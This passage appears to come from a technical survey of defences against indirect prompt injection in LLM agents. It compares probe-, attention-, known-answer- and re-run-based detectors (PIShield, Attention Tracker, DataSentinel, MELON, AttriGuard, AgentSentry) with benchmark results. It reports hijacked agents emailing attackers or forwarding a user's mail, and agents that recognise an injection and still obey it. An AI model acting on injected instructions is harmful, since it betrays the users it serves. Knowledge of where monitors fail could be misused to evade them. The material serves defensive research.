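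The detectors with an adjustable threshold had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61, so changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. Training on web attacks helped only with the attack in the training data. A simple classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on the malicious comments caught 90% of the comments held back for testing but no examples of any other attack, which agrees with what Liu found for PIGuard.

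The test may understate how well PromptArmor works in use, because the judge was given only a piece of text, without the user's request, and was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shi and colleagues found that stronger models make better judges, so a current one might catch more of the same texts. But even a stronger model can't detect some attacks from the text alone. To catch the false email address in the earlier example, a detector would need either the colleague's real address or evidence that the agent was about to use an address from the page.

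## Detectors that read the model's internal activity

While an LLM reads a web page, it computes thousands of numbers for every token, and those numbers can differ between a clean page and one with an injected instruction. Some detectors read these numbers instead of the text. In principle, they can estimate whether this particular model is about to follow instructions on the page, which no text classifier can do. Most have turned out to detect only that an instruction is present, and some react largely to features of the conversation unrelated to an attack.

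### Hidden states, attention and linear probes

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that Gupta and Tembey tested, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers.

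Attention moves information between tokens. A layer can contain many attention heads. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. A head might put 0.3 of its weight on the user's request, 0.1 on the web page and the rest on the system instructions. Detectors mostly use the last token before the model's reply, because its hidden state can draw on the whole prompt and determines the first word of the reply.

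A linear probe converts a hidden state into a score:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If h had only two numbers, (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score would be 0.82. Developers train a probe on labelled examples, as they would a text classifier, but they adjust only w and b and leave the language model unchanged. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

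Like the classifiers that react to trigger words, a probe can learn the wrong feature. If its positive examples were longer than its negative ones, it may have learned to measure length.

### What each detector reads

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues developed, compares the model's hidden state before and after it reads outside data, such as a web page. A classifier scores the difference h₁ − h₀, where h₀ is the state after the user's request and h₁ is the state after the page. The method assumes that an ordinary page adds information to the task, while an injected one replaces the task. It is therefore harder to catch an attack that keeps the task, such as a page that tells the model to answer the user's question incorrectly.

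Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured attention instead. They noticed that when a prompt contained an injection, certain heads moved their weight from the user's instruction to the injected one. To find these heads, they took 30 harmless sentences, made a second copy of each with a simple override command added, and compared the attention that each head gave to the instruction. They kept a head only if its average on the clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, was still above its average on the attacked ones plus four standard deviations. In the public version of the code, each of the chosen heads then contributes

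focus = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(data)),

where A is the weight that the last token gives to that part of the prompt. The head in the earlier example has a focus of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If an injection shifted its weights to 0.05 and 0.45, the focus would fall to 0.1. The detector averages the focus over the chosen heads and raises an alarm when the average is too low. Hung and colleagues also found that the kinds of attack that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the instruction, so the signal seems to have some connection with override.

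*PIShield* dispenses with the user's instruction. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, gave a model only the outside text and trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the final token. Their training set had 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 into which they had inserted an instruction from a public collection. The probe wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean inputs on average and missed 1.4% of attacks. It detects whether the text contains an instruction, so, as they acknowledge, it can raise false alarms on documents that legitimately contain one. (Another detector, AlignSentinel, tries to tell such instructions from hostile ones.)

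In the same tests, both older methods wrongly flagged most clean long documents. On two collections of long texts, TaskTracker flagged 86% and 71% of the clean inputs and Attention Tracker flagged 99% and 98%, compared with 2% and none for PIShield. Attention Tracker probably fails because a long page has more tokens to attend to, so the instruction's share of the attention shrinks even when the page contains no attack.

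A probe usually reads a single layer, which its developers choose on validation data. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, let several layers vote. If each of L layers wrongly flags at most a share β of clean texts, and their errors are independent, then the probability that at least a fraction q of the layers flag a clean text is at most

exp(−2L(q − β)²).

With 20 layers, β = 0.1 and a simple majority, the limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.17%. The assumption that non-adjacent layers are independent is weak, because every layer adds to the output of the layers below it. A text that causes a false alarm in one layer will often cause one in others, so the real false-alarm rate could be well above the limit.

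Most of these detectors were developed on single prompts, but Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on agents that take several steps. They ran most of their models through about 61,600 AgentDojo tasks each and recorded the hidden state each time the agent was about to reply or act. They labelled a state positive for "exposure" if the latest tool result contained injected text, whether or not the agent then obeyed it.

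The training data covered eight combinations of application, attack wording and system instructions. In the strictest test, where all three were new, AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They chose the layer for each model by its score on this same test, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. For Qwen3-8B, they also trained a probe to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. Its AUROC on new data was between 0.825 and 0.891, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure, so the hidden state at a single step indicated what the agent had just read more reliably than what it would end up doing.

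*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its probes, trained to separate hijacked runs from runs in which the agent stayed on its task, caught more than 93% of hijacked runs at a 5% false-positive rate for seven of nine models. But every attack succeeded against three of the nine models, so the runs in which those models stayed on task presumably contained no injection. A probe trained on such data could succeed by detecting only whether an injection was present, not whether the agent followed it. The training and test examples also came from the same set of runs in one banking application.

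The role probes that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion also provide a signal for detection. They score how strongly the model treats a piece of text as coming from the user. In figures that Gupta and Tembey cite, 2% of the injections with the lowest scores succeeded, compared with 70% of those with the highest. This is evidence that the score is related to override, although the probe's training data contained no attacks.

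A concept readout needs no attack labels to translate a hidden state into words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built one, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change in a hidden state at layer ℓ would alter the states in the final layer, averaged over many ordinary prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ gives an approximate final-layer state, which the model's output step converts into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to use later. In one example, the J-lens showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had identified some search results as a prompt injection, although the model never mentioned this in its reply.

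### Successful and failed attacks

Gupta and Tembey tested five of these signals on the same inputs: Attention Tracker, PIShield, the exposure probe, a role probe and the J-lens. To turn the J-lens into a detector, they recorded how highly words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud" ranked, then trained a classifier on the rankings. This detector also uses the first 20 tokens of the reply, so unlike the other four, it can't flag an attack before the model begins to answer.

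They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 2,000 attacks for each and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. Every prompt contained a trusted task and a labelled block of outside content. An LLM judged twice whether the model had done what the attacker wanted, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. Quoting, translating or refusing the injected instruction didn't count as success. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. None of the detectors had been trained on these outcomes.

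The table gives the AUROC for each group of attacks against the harmless inputs.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

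Across all attacks on Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield had nearly the same AUROC (0.794 and 0.793), but they were good at detecting different attacks. PIShield ranked a failed attack above a harmless input about 90% of the time, but a successful attack only 64% of the time.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant instruction leaves a strong trace in the hidden state and is also easy for the model to refuse. PIShield, which was trained to separate texts with instructions from texts without them, detects such attacks well. A subtler attack can leave a weaker trace and still shape the reply. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the outside text when it is about to respond. Because a model can't follow an instruction in that text without drawing on it, this score is closer to measuring whether an injected instruction overrides the original ones, while PIShield's is closer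 to measuring whether an instruction is present.

*BASIS* supports the distinction between detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed. Gupta and Tembey report that their probe for the presence of an injection had an AUROC of 1.000, but when the same score was used to predict which attacks would succeed, AUROC fell to 0.707. A probe trained directly on success reached 0.953. So the model's internal activity contains information about whether an injection will succeed before the model replies, but a detector trained on presence doesn't reliably pick it up.

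The comparison has some weaknesses. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with versions strengthened using a single recipe. These account for 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen but 234 of the 569 on Gemma, so a detector's results on Gemma could depend heavily on how it handles that recipe. The two groups may also differ in wording, length or type of attack. The order of the results is the same on both models, which makes coincidence less likely. However, tests on two models of similar size with one tidy prompt format don't establish how Attention Tracker performs on an agent's long tool outputs.

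### Recognition without resistance

The 47% figure for risks that a model recognised but didn't resist comes from 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. Dong and colleagues had another LLM read the agent's written reasoning and next action at each step. The reasoning never mentioned a risk in 30.9% of the steps, and the agent identified the problem and took a safe action in only 22.1%.

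This limits what an operator can learn from the agent's written reasoning. When the agent reasoned defensively and acted safely at one of these steps, the attack ultimately failed 92.9% of the time. But only 47.8% of failed attacks were preceded by such a step, so an operator can infer little about the outcome from the absence of a defensive remark.

Dong and colleagues tried to use the probe to close the gap. Whenever its score passed 0.5, their software began the model's reasoning with a short reminder that the tool result might contain a task the user hadn't set. On difficult AgentDojo attacks, this cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9%, and benign utility rose slightly, from 65.6% to 69.1%. When the software added the reminder at every step, the attack success rate was similar, at 3.6%, but utility dropped to 54.3%. The reminder therefore accounted for the drop in successful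 attacks, and the probe preserved utility by keeping the reminder out of most harmless steps.

Even then, some agents took the wrong action after reasoning correctly. In one case, the user wanted a well-rated French restaurant in Paris open on Sundays. The model had the reminder, picked a restaurant and wrote that it would give the user the details, but its next action was to send an email to an outside address.

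The probe's score may not reflect whether the model recognizes an attack. Dong and colleagues put 128 statements to each of their eight models in a two-choice format, and checked which answers rose and fell with the probe's score and also predicted exposure. The statement that a prompt-injection risk was present wasn't the best match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, which would also be true of plenty of harmless text.

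### What probes learn from their training data

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested how much of an exposure probe's high score comes from the injection. On six open models, they followed Dong and colleagues' procedure, in which the negative examples are other steps of attacked runs, such as those before the agent opens the page. The positive examples therefore tend to come at particular points in the conversation, just after the agent has read an unusually long tool result.

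To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on seven numbers that don't involve the model's internals:

- the step number
- the number of messages so far
- the number of tool outputs so far
- whether the latest message is a tool output
- the length of the prompt
- the length of the latest tool output
- the total length of all tool outputs

This classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had been trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. With only the first four numbers, which describe the position in the conversation, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so the usual test can provide little evidence that they detect anything more than this classifier does.

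Kale and Vishwanath then built test cases that hold the position fixed. In the email example, the attacked case is the moment after the agent fetches a page containing an injected sentence. The clean case is the same moment in a run where nobody has altered the page. A harmless look-alike uses the attack's formatting but contains an ordinary notice, such as a change to a meeting time. They also inserted plain instructions meant for human readers, and removed the formatting around the attacker's request to test whether the probe would still detect it.

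At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. It ranked the attack above its clean twin 87% of the time, but it would have raised most of its alarms on these test cases even with no injection on the page.

Kale and Vishwanath fixed this by changing the training data. For attacks in the main format, they added the clean twin and a look-alike as negative examples and the attacker's unformatted request as a positive one. They also added the other steps from clean runs. With these changes, neither position nor formatting could separate the two classes. The table shows the medians over the six models, in per cent.

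| | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Instructions to people flagged | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Unformatted attacks caught | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
| Successful attacks caught, threshold from training applications | 79 | 95 | 80 | 82 |
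| Successful attacks caught, threshold from the tested application | 86 | 94 | 87 | 74 |

The first four rows use the default threshold. In the last two, the threshold is the score that flags 1% of normal tool outputs, either in the applications used for training or in the one under test. Kale and Vishwanath also changed how they fitted the classifier. On the standard data, the new classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications, so the new examples account for most of the drop in false alarms. They account for less of the rise in successful attacks caught, because the new classifier already caught 91% on the standard data.

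Most clean twins score below a threshold that flags only 1% of normal outputs, which hides much of the problem. At the threshold from the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes in familiar applications, and the matched probe flagged 2%. An operator who sets a strict threshold will therefore see far fewer false alarms than the figures of 80% and 98% suggest. Companies have good reason to use probes as a first filter, since they take little compute.

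These results may also explain a disagreement about where the signal comes from. Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked for detection in a version of Llama that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and concluded that such training creates the signal. Dong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 in two Qwen models that also hadn't had this training. The two studies used different models and labels, but Dong and colleagues' probes may have partly detected position in the conversation, which a model can represent without having learned to follow instructions.

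A detector may not need hidden states to catch AgentDojo's attacks. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simpler classifier that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. With the matched data, it ranked attacks above their clean counterparts 99% of the time in both familiar and new applications, at least as well as the probe. But in new applications, it flagged none of the unformatted attacks at the default threshold, and with a threshold from the training applications it caught only 38% of successful attacks, against 82% for the probe. The probe depends less on exact wording, and its threshold carries over better to new applications.

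### New applications and new datasets

In applications that the matched probe had never seen, false alarms stayed low, but detection became uneven across models. When Kale and Vishwanath allowed each probe to flag 5% of clean twins, the matched probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B and 82% on Gemma-4-31B, compared with 78% and 30% for the standard probe. Both did poorly on Qwen3.5-9B, where the matched probe caught 31% and the standard probe 23%. On the two Nemotron models, the matched probe was slightly worse than the standard one. Training on three applications instead of two made almost no difference.

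Many of the attacks that the matched probe missed would have failed anyway. On Qwen3.5-9B, the agent fell for 8% of the attacks the probe missed and 49% of those it caught. The results were similar for three other models, but gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B didn't show this pattern, so operators can't count on it.

The benchmark could partly explain even the results for familiar applications. AgentDojo uses the same attacker account throughout an application, so a probe may learn to react to that bank account or email address. The correction for formatting only partly carried over to other attack formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% for the format in its training data.

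The dataset an example comes from can give away its label, just as its position in a conversation can. If most training attacks come from one source and most harmless texts from another, a probe can do well by recognising the source. Testing on examples from the same sources doesn't reveal this, as with PIGuard on BIPIA. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains the probe on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin (2026) applied this test to activation probes in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Gupta and Tembey report that the probes had been relying on dataset identity and did substantially worse on datasets outside the training set.

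In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) trained a hidden-state classifier on a single dataset and tested it on three others. Its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.99 on new examples from its own dataset, but its average on the other three was 0.58, not much better than chance. The classifier read only the last layer, which Zou and colleagues had found isn't the best one, so a different layer might have generalized better.

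Kawasaki and Lee mainly studied Attention Tracker. Hung and colleagues had reported that the attention heads they selected on synthetic sentences worked on other data without further training. Kawasaki and Lee confirmed this on a set of short, single prompts, where the average AUROC over five models was 0.97. The average was lower on LLMail-Inject (0.89), InjecAgent (0.72) and AgentDojo (0.57).

Kawasaki and Lee also found why AgentDojo was so difficult, at least for the one small model they examined in detail. Attention Tracker relies on attacks drawing attention away from the user's instruction, but in AgentDojo, 41.7% of the attention heads gave the instruction a larger share of their attention under attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads. Kawasaki and Lee replaced the rule with a classifier that weights every head and can use a shift in either direction. The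 classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on that dataset, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker with the same training data. It reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on any of the other datasets.

The AgentDojo sample had 51 cases, so the figures are uncertain, but the gap from Gupta and Tembey's 0.949 is too large to ignore. Gupta and Tembey's prompts use a fixed format that separates the task from outside content, while AgentDojo's tool outputs are long and structured. Kawasaki and Lee also didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and Attention Tracker had done poorly on failed attacks in Gupta and Tembey's tests. It seems that attention carries information about override in short prompts with clear boundaries, but that nobody has yet shown the same for agents carrying out tasks.

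### Who can run these detectors

All of these methods need the model's hidden states or attention weights, but companies that sell access to closed models normally return only text. The model's provider can use these detectors, and so can operators who host an open model, but a developer who builds an email assistant on another company's closed model normally can't.

Attention weights are harder to collect than hidden states, even for a host. The fast software that normally computes attention doesn't return the weights, so the host has to use a slower method that stores them. Kawasaki and Lee found that this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a 2,048-token prompt, while a hidden-state classifier needed 2.2. The score uses only the last token's weights, so better software could reduce this overhead.

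A developer who can't access a closed model's hidden states can run a small open model beside it and probe that instead, as Zou and colleagues recommend. Dong and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to read the recorded runs of other models, and its probe detected exposure to injections about as well as each model's own probe. Like a text classifier, the second model can detect that an injection is present. But its hidden states can't show whether the first model is about to obey the injection, so this method lacks the direct evidence that makes internal signals attractive.

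## Tests that re-run the model to see what caused an action

Several detectors change one part of a model's input, run the model again and compare the two outputs. This works even with a closed model, whose hidden states the operator can't read. If an agent proposes sending an email whenever a certain web page is in its context, and never otherwise, the page probably caused the proposal.

Some methods hide the user's request and treat an action as suspicious if the model still proposes it. Others keep the request but weaken the outside text, and treat an action as suspicious if the model no longer proposes it.

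### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

The simplest method doesn't involve the agent at all. The operator gives a separate detection model a trivial task whose answer the attacker can't know, such as repeating a random string of seven letters, and tells it to ignore the text that follows. The web page or email comes next. If the string is missing from the reply, something in the text has probably diverted the model. With g for the detection model, s for the instruction containing the secret k, and x for the outside text, the rule is

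flag x if k ∉ g(s + x).

This method is called known-answer detection, and *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. In one of the paper's examples, the detection model reads a line from a film review and returns the secret. When someone has added a second task after the same line, the model does that task instead of returning the secret.

Known-answer detection comes closer to detecting an override than a text classifier does, because it measures whether the text can divert a model. But it tests a separate model that has been told to repeat a string, so the result may not hold for the agent doing the user's task. Liu and colleagues tested it on seven text-processing jobs, such as spam detection and summarisation. It wrongly flagged 1% to 10% of clean texts, depending on the job, and missed up to 21% of attacks written by an optimisation program.

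Known-answer detection depends on the detection model being vulnerable to injection. A model that resists an injection will repeat the secret, and the attack will go undetected, so a more robust model could well be a worse choice here, even though stronger models make better judges. When Liu and colleagues used two models hardened against injection as detection models, the models missed 99% and 95% of a set of tailored attacks. About one in twenty of the missed attacks still succeeded when the same model performed the actual task, so a model that resists a text during the test may not resist it later.

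DataSentinel therefore trains the detection model to be easier to divert, but only by injected instructions. The training is a game with two alternating moves. First, a simulated attacker searches for text that makes the application's model do the attacker's task while the detection model still returns the secret. Then the developers adjust the detection model to minimise

−(average loss on attacked texts) + β × (average loss on clean texts).

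The loss is low when the model repeats the secret. The first term therefore trains the model not to repeat the secret when the input contains an attack, the second trains it to repeat the secret when the input is clean, and β sets the balance between them. The method is called minimax because the developers minimise a quantity the attacker has just maximised. Liu and colleagues ran three rounds with 500 summarisation examples, which took about three hours on one graphics card.

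The trained detector flagged at most 1% of clean texts on each of the seven jobs and missed at most 7% of attacks for each of nine published attack types. Each check took about 1.6 seconds, while the application's own model took 15.3 seconds to do its job.

Liu and colleagues report two limits of DataSentinel. It is weak when the attacker's task is of the same type as the user's. For example, if an application classifies the sentiment of reviews and the attacker only wants a different classification, misleading data is enough without an instruction. In that case, DataSentinel missed 87% of tailored attacks. It can also raise false alarms on data that legitimately contains instructions, because the detection model follows those too. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the detector more context, such as the chat history. *DataSentinel* presents its training as a remedy for adaptive attacks, but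 *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) reports a structural flaw in known-answer detection that fine-tuning can't easily repair.

The good results also didn't carry over to agents. He et al. ran DataSentinel on AgentDojo with four fixed attacks. The average attack success rate fell only from 16.9% to 14.0% with Gemini-2.5 Flash as the agent, and from 15.5% to 11.8% with Llama-3.3-70B. Benign utility fell by about 6.5 percentage points with both. DataSentinel was trained on short news items, which look nothing like a tool's structured output, so it may be another detector that works only on inputs resembling its training data.

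### MELON hides the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, apply the comparison to the agent's own tool calls. An agent that is serving the user needs the user's request to decide what to do next. Once an injection has taken over, the agent can get its next action from the tool outputs alone. In the notation used earlier for the agent's context, a successful attack means that

P(Aₜ | T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁) ≈ P(Aₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁).

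The probability of the next action Aₜ barely changes when the model loses sight of the user's task T and its own earlier actions. At a harmless step, the left side should be much larger than the right. MELON can't compute these probabilities through a closed model's interface, so it hides T and checks whether the same call still appears. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The software joins all the tool outputs so far into one block.
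2. It runs the agent's model on that block without the user's request or the earlier actions. A neutral prompt takes their place, which asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds.
3. It stores any tool calls from this masked run in a cache.
4. It lets the original agent propose its next tool calls.
5. It compares each proposed call with every call in the cache, and stops the agent if any pair is similar enough.

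For the last step, the software writes each call as a short string, such as send_email(recipients=…), and an embedding model converts the string into a vector φ. The similarity of a proposed call c and a cached call h is

sim(c, h) = φ(c)·φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|),

and the alarm threshold is 0.8. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients. For bank transfers, it compares the recipient and the amount, and for other tools all the arguments. Two emails to the same address therefore count as the same action even if their texts differ.

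The re-run replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that tells the model to obey instructions. This prompt leads the model to carry out an injected task if there is one and otherwise to write a plain summary. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the user's request without replacing it, the model sometimes imitated the calls it saw in the tool outputs, which made the comparison between runs less reliable.

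The cache makes it possible to match tool calls that the two runs make at different steps. A hijacked agent may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's, while the masked run has no user task and starts the attacker's immediately. Without the cache, the success rate of the strongest of four attacks on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 1.75%. Comparing the agent's whole replies, instead of only its tool calls, raised the rate to 17.33%.

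In the running example, suppose first that the page is clean. The agent has fetched it and proposes an email to the colleague. In the masked run, the model receives only the page, finds no instructions and writes a summary. The cache is empty, so the email matches nothing and the agent sends it.

Now suppose an injected instruction on the page asks for an email to the attacker. The masked run follows it, so the cache holds a call to send_email with the attacker's address. If the original agent also follows the instruction, it proposes nearly the same call, and MELON blocks the call before the email is sent.

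If the agent resists, it proposes an email to the colleague, and MELON should let it through. MELON doesn't raise an alarm every time the masked run makes a call, because that would also stop agents that ignored the injection. But here the strings for the two runs' calls differ only in the address, so their embeddings must be far enough apart for MELON to treat the calls as different. Zhu and colleagues warn that with a low threshold, MELON could match a transfer to a friend with one to an attacker. In their tests, however, thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 gave almost the same results.

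On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of the four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. Benign utility fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. Utility under attack fell from 69.08% to 58.78%, partly because MELON ends the whole task when it raises an alarm. Combining MELON with repeating the user's request after each tool output recovered most of the lost utility and left the attack success rate at 0.32%.

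MELON raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that in all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow outside instructions, for example by paying a bill or doing everything on a to-do list. They argue that such requests are real security risks and that the alarms are justified, though a user who wanted the bill paid might disagree. When a document contains the details of an action the user wants, the masked run can propose the same action without seeing the request, which triggers the alarm.

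They also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 73% of them, the attacker reached the goal through the agent's text alone, so there was no tool call to compare. In the others, the agent worked towards the attacker's goal in both runs but made different calls.

The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to an extension that averages the comparison over n different neutral prompts. Its limit on the false alarm rate has the same form as the one for votes among a model's layers, and relies on the same doubtful assumption that errors are independent. If harmless actions have an expected similarity of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, using 100 prompts gives a limit of about 0.03%, but would take 100 extra model runs per step. The AgentDojo results used only one neutral prompt, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

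### AttriGuard weakens the outside text

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, keeps the user's request and rewrites the tool outputs so that they still give the agent information but no longer push it towards an action. When the agent runs again with the rewritten outputs, it should still make the calls that the user's request supports but not those that an injection caused.

They define the control effect of the tool outputs on a call c as

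CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes c in its real context, and p₀(c) is the probability when the outputs supply only information. If p is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.8, the control effect is about 0.12 and the user's request accounts for most of the action. If p₀ is 0.01, the control effect is 4.5 and the action depends on the outside text. Closed models don't reveal these probabilities, and no one can strip a text of exactly its steering force. AttriGuard therefore approximates the quantity with one extra run, called the shadow run, and a yes-or-no answer.

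The shadow run must differ from the real one only in the tool outputs. If it ran freely from the start, it might search in a different order or skip a step, and the two runs would then differ for reasons unrelated to an attack. To prevent this, AttriGuard copies the agent's real past actions into the shadow run word for word and lets the model choose only the next action. AttriGuard calls this teacher-forced replay, after a training technique in which a model continues from the correct earlier text instead of its own output.

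A second model rewrites each new tool output, at one of three levels:

- Level 1 turns structured data into sentences, because models tend to treat anything that looks like a function call as something to run. A record with an amount and a recipient becomes a sentence stating both.
- Level 2 also changes direct address into reported speech. "Please send Priya the minutes" would become a statement that the text asks for Priya to receive the minutes.
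- Level 3 also weakens claims that one thing requires another, so that a payment described as necessary becomes one that the text calls relevant.

The main experiments use level 2. In a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini with one of the stronger attacks, 12.17% of attacks succeeded at level 1 and none succeeded at levels 2 and 3. Benign utility was 76.5%, 70.6% and 67.6% at the three levels, so each further level of rewriting removed some useful information. When the agent skipped the comparison and worked from the rewritten outputs, benign utility fell to 61.8%. AttriGuard avoids much of that loss because the real agent still reads the original outputs.

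AttriGuard doesn't require identical calls, because a model may word an email differently each time. If the shadow run doesn't use the same tool, the proposed call fails the check. If it uses the same tool with the same arguments, apart from formatting, the call passes. If the arguments differ in other ways, an LLM judge uses the user's task and both calls to decide whether the proposed call still serves the task. Requiring exact matches lowered benign utility from 70.6% to 64.7% in the same test.

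In the running example, the shadow run on a clean page emails the colleague a slightly different summary, and the judge accepts the real email. If an injected instruction has led the real agent to email the attacker, the shadow run still has the user's request and emails the colleague. Both runs use the same tool but with different recipients, so the judge should reject the real call. If the attacker wanted a bank transfer, the shadow run would make none, and AttriGuard would reject the call without consulting the judge. When a call is rejected, AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent can continue with the summary.

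He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four static attacks, which use fixed text that doesn't respond to the defence. They report an attack success rate of 0% and a loss of benign utility of about 3%. The largest loss was about 20%, for Llama-3.3-70B on travel tasks. Llama used about twice as many tokens with the defence, and the average run took 41 seconds instead of 14. Attackers who adapt their text to AttriGuard sometimes succeed.

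The zero figure excludes 62 of the benchmark's 944 attack cases. He and colleagues removed them because either the attacker's goal needed no tool call or the user had left the decision entirely to outside text. For the second kind of case, they argue that an attacker who can edit a to-do list the user wants carried out doesn't need to hijack anything.

### AgentSentry changes both

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. After each tool output, it can compare up to four versions of the agent's next step. Each version pairs either the user's request or a fixed prompt with either the original tool output or a cleaned copy. The fixed prompt asks whether the tool output contains instructions for the agent and, if so, what they are. The cleaned copy leaves out the passages that this prompt identified as instructions. None of the tool calls in these runs takes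 effect.

For a proposed call a, the main score is

S = p(a | request, original output) − p(a | request, cleaned output),

where each p is the share of runs that propose exactly that call. In the published experiments there is one run of each version, so each p is 0 or 1, and S = 1 means that the call disappeared after the cleaning. A second score measures whether the action that the fixed prompt drew out also disappears. The immediate alarm requires both scores to be positive. AgentSentry can therefore insist on exact matches without stopping every email that the model words differently, because a harmless page should give the fixed prompt nothing to report. Two further rules look at trends over three steps and at calls that match an earlier suspicious action, in case an injection takes effect late.

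In one AgentDojo case, the user wants to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward the user's emails. At the first step, the fixed prompt elicits the attacker's goal, but the agent is only looking up a contact, which it would also do with the cleaned entry. It then creates the lunch event, as the user wanted. At the third step, it proposes to read the unread emails, but no longer does so when AgentSentry removes the instruction. AgentSentry raises the alarm only at this step, whereas a text classifier would have flagged the calendar entry at the start.

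After an alarm, AgentSentry removes the suspicious passages and lets the agent continue from the cleaned text. This accounts for most of its advantage in utility. An agent running Qwen3-Max completed 92.3% of attacked office tasks with the full AgentSentry and 55.4% with a version that stopped at the alarm. No attack succeeded against either version.

The protection was weaker over longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks in which the injected text influenced an action only after several intervening steps or through the agent's memory, and 11 succeeded. The defence also intervened in nine of 96 harmless tasks. AgentSentry needs the exact wording of the evidence to remain intact until the attacker's action appears, which becomes less likely as the agent summarises and combines its sources.

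### Results from different teams

All three developers tested their defences on AgentDojo, and the later developers also re-ran the earlier defences. The table gives, in per cent, average attack success, benign utility without and with the defence, and the share of harmless tasks in which the defence intervened.

| Defence | Tested by | Agent's model | Attack success | Benign utility | Harmless tasks interrupted |
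|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.2 | 80.4 → 68.0 | 9.3 |
| MELON | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1.0 | 78.4 → 56.7 | 23.7 |
| MELON | Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 1.3 | 74.9 → 63.9 | – |
| MELON | He and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 10.5 | 59.8 → 54.4 | – |
| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 59.8 → 54.4 | – |
| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 57.6 → 67.4 | – |
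| AttriGuard | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.2 | 78.4 → 73.2 | 25.8 |
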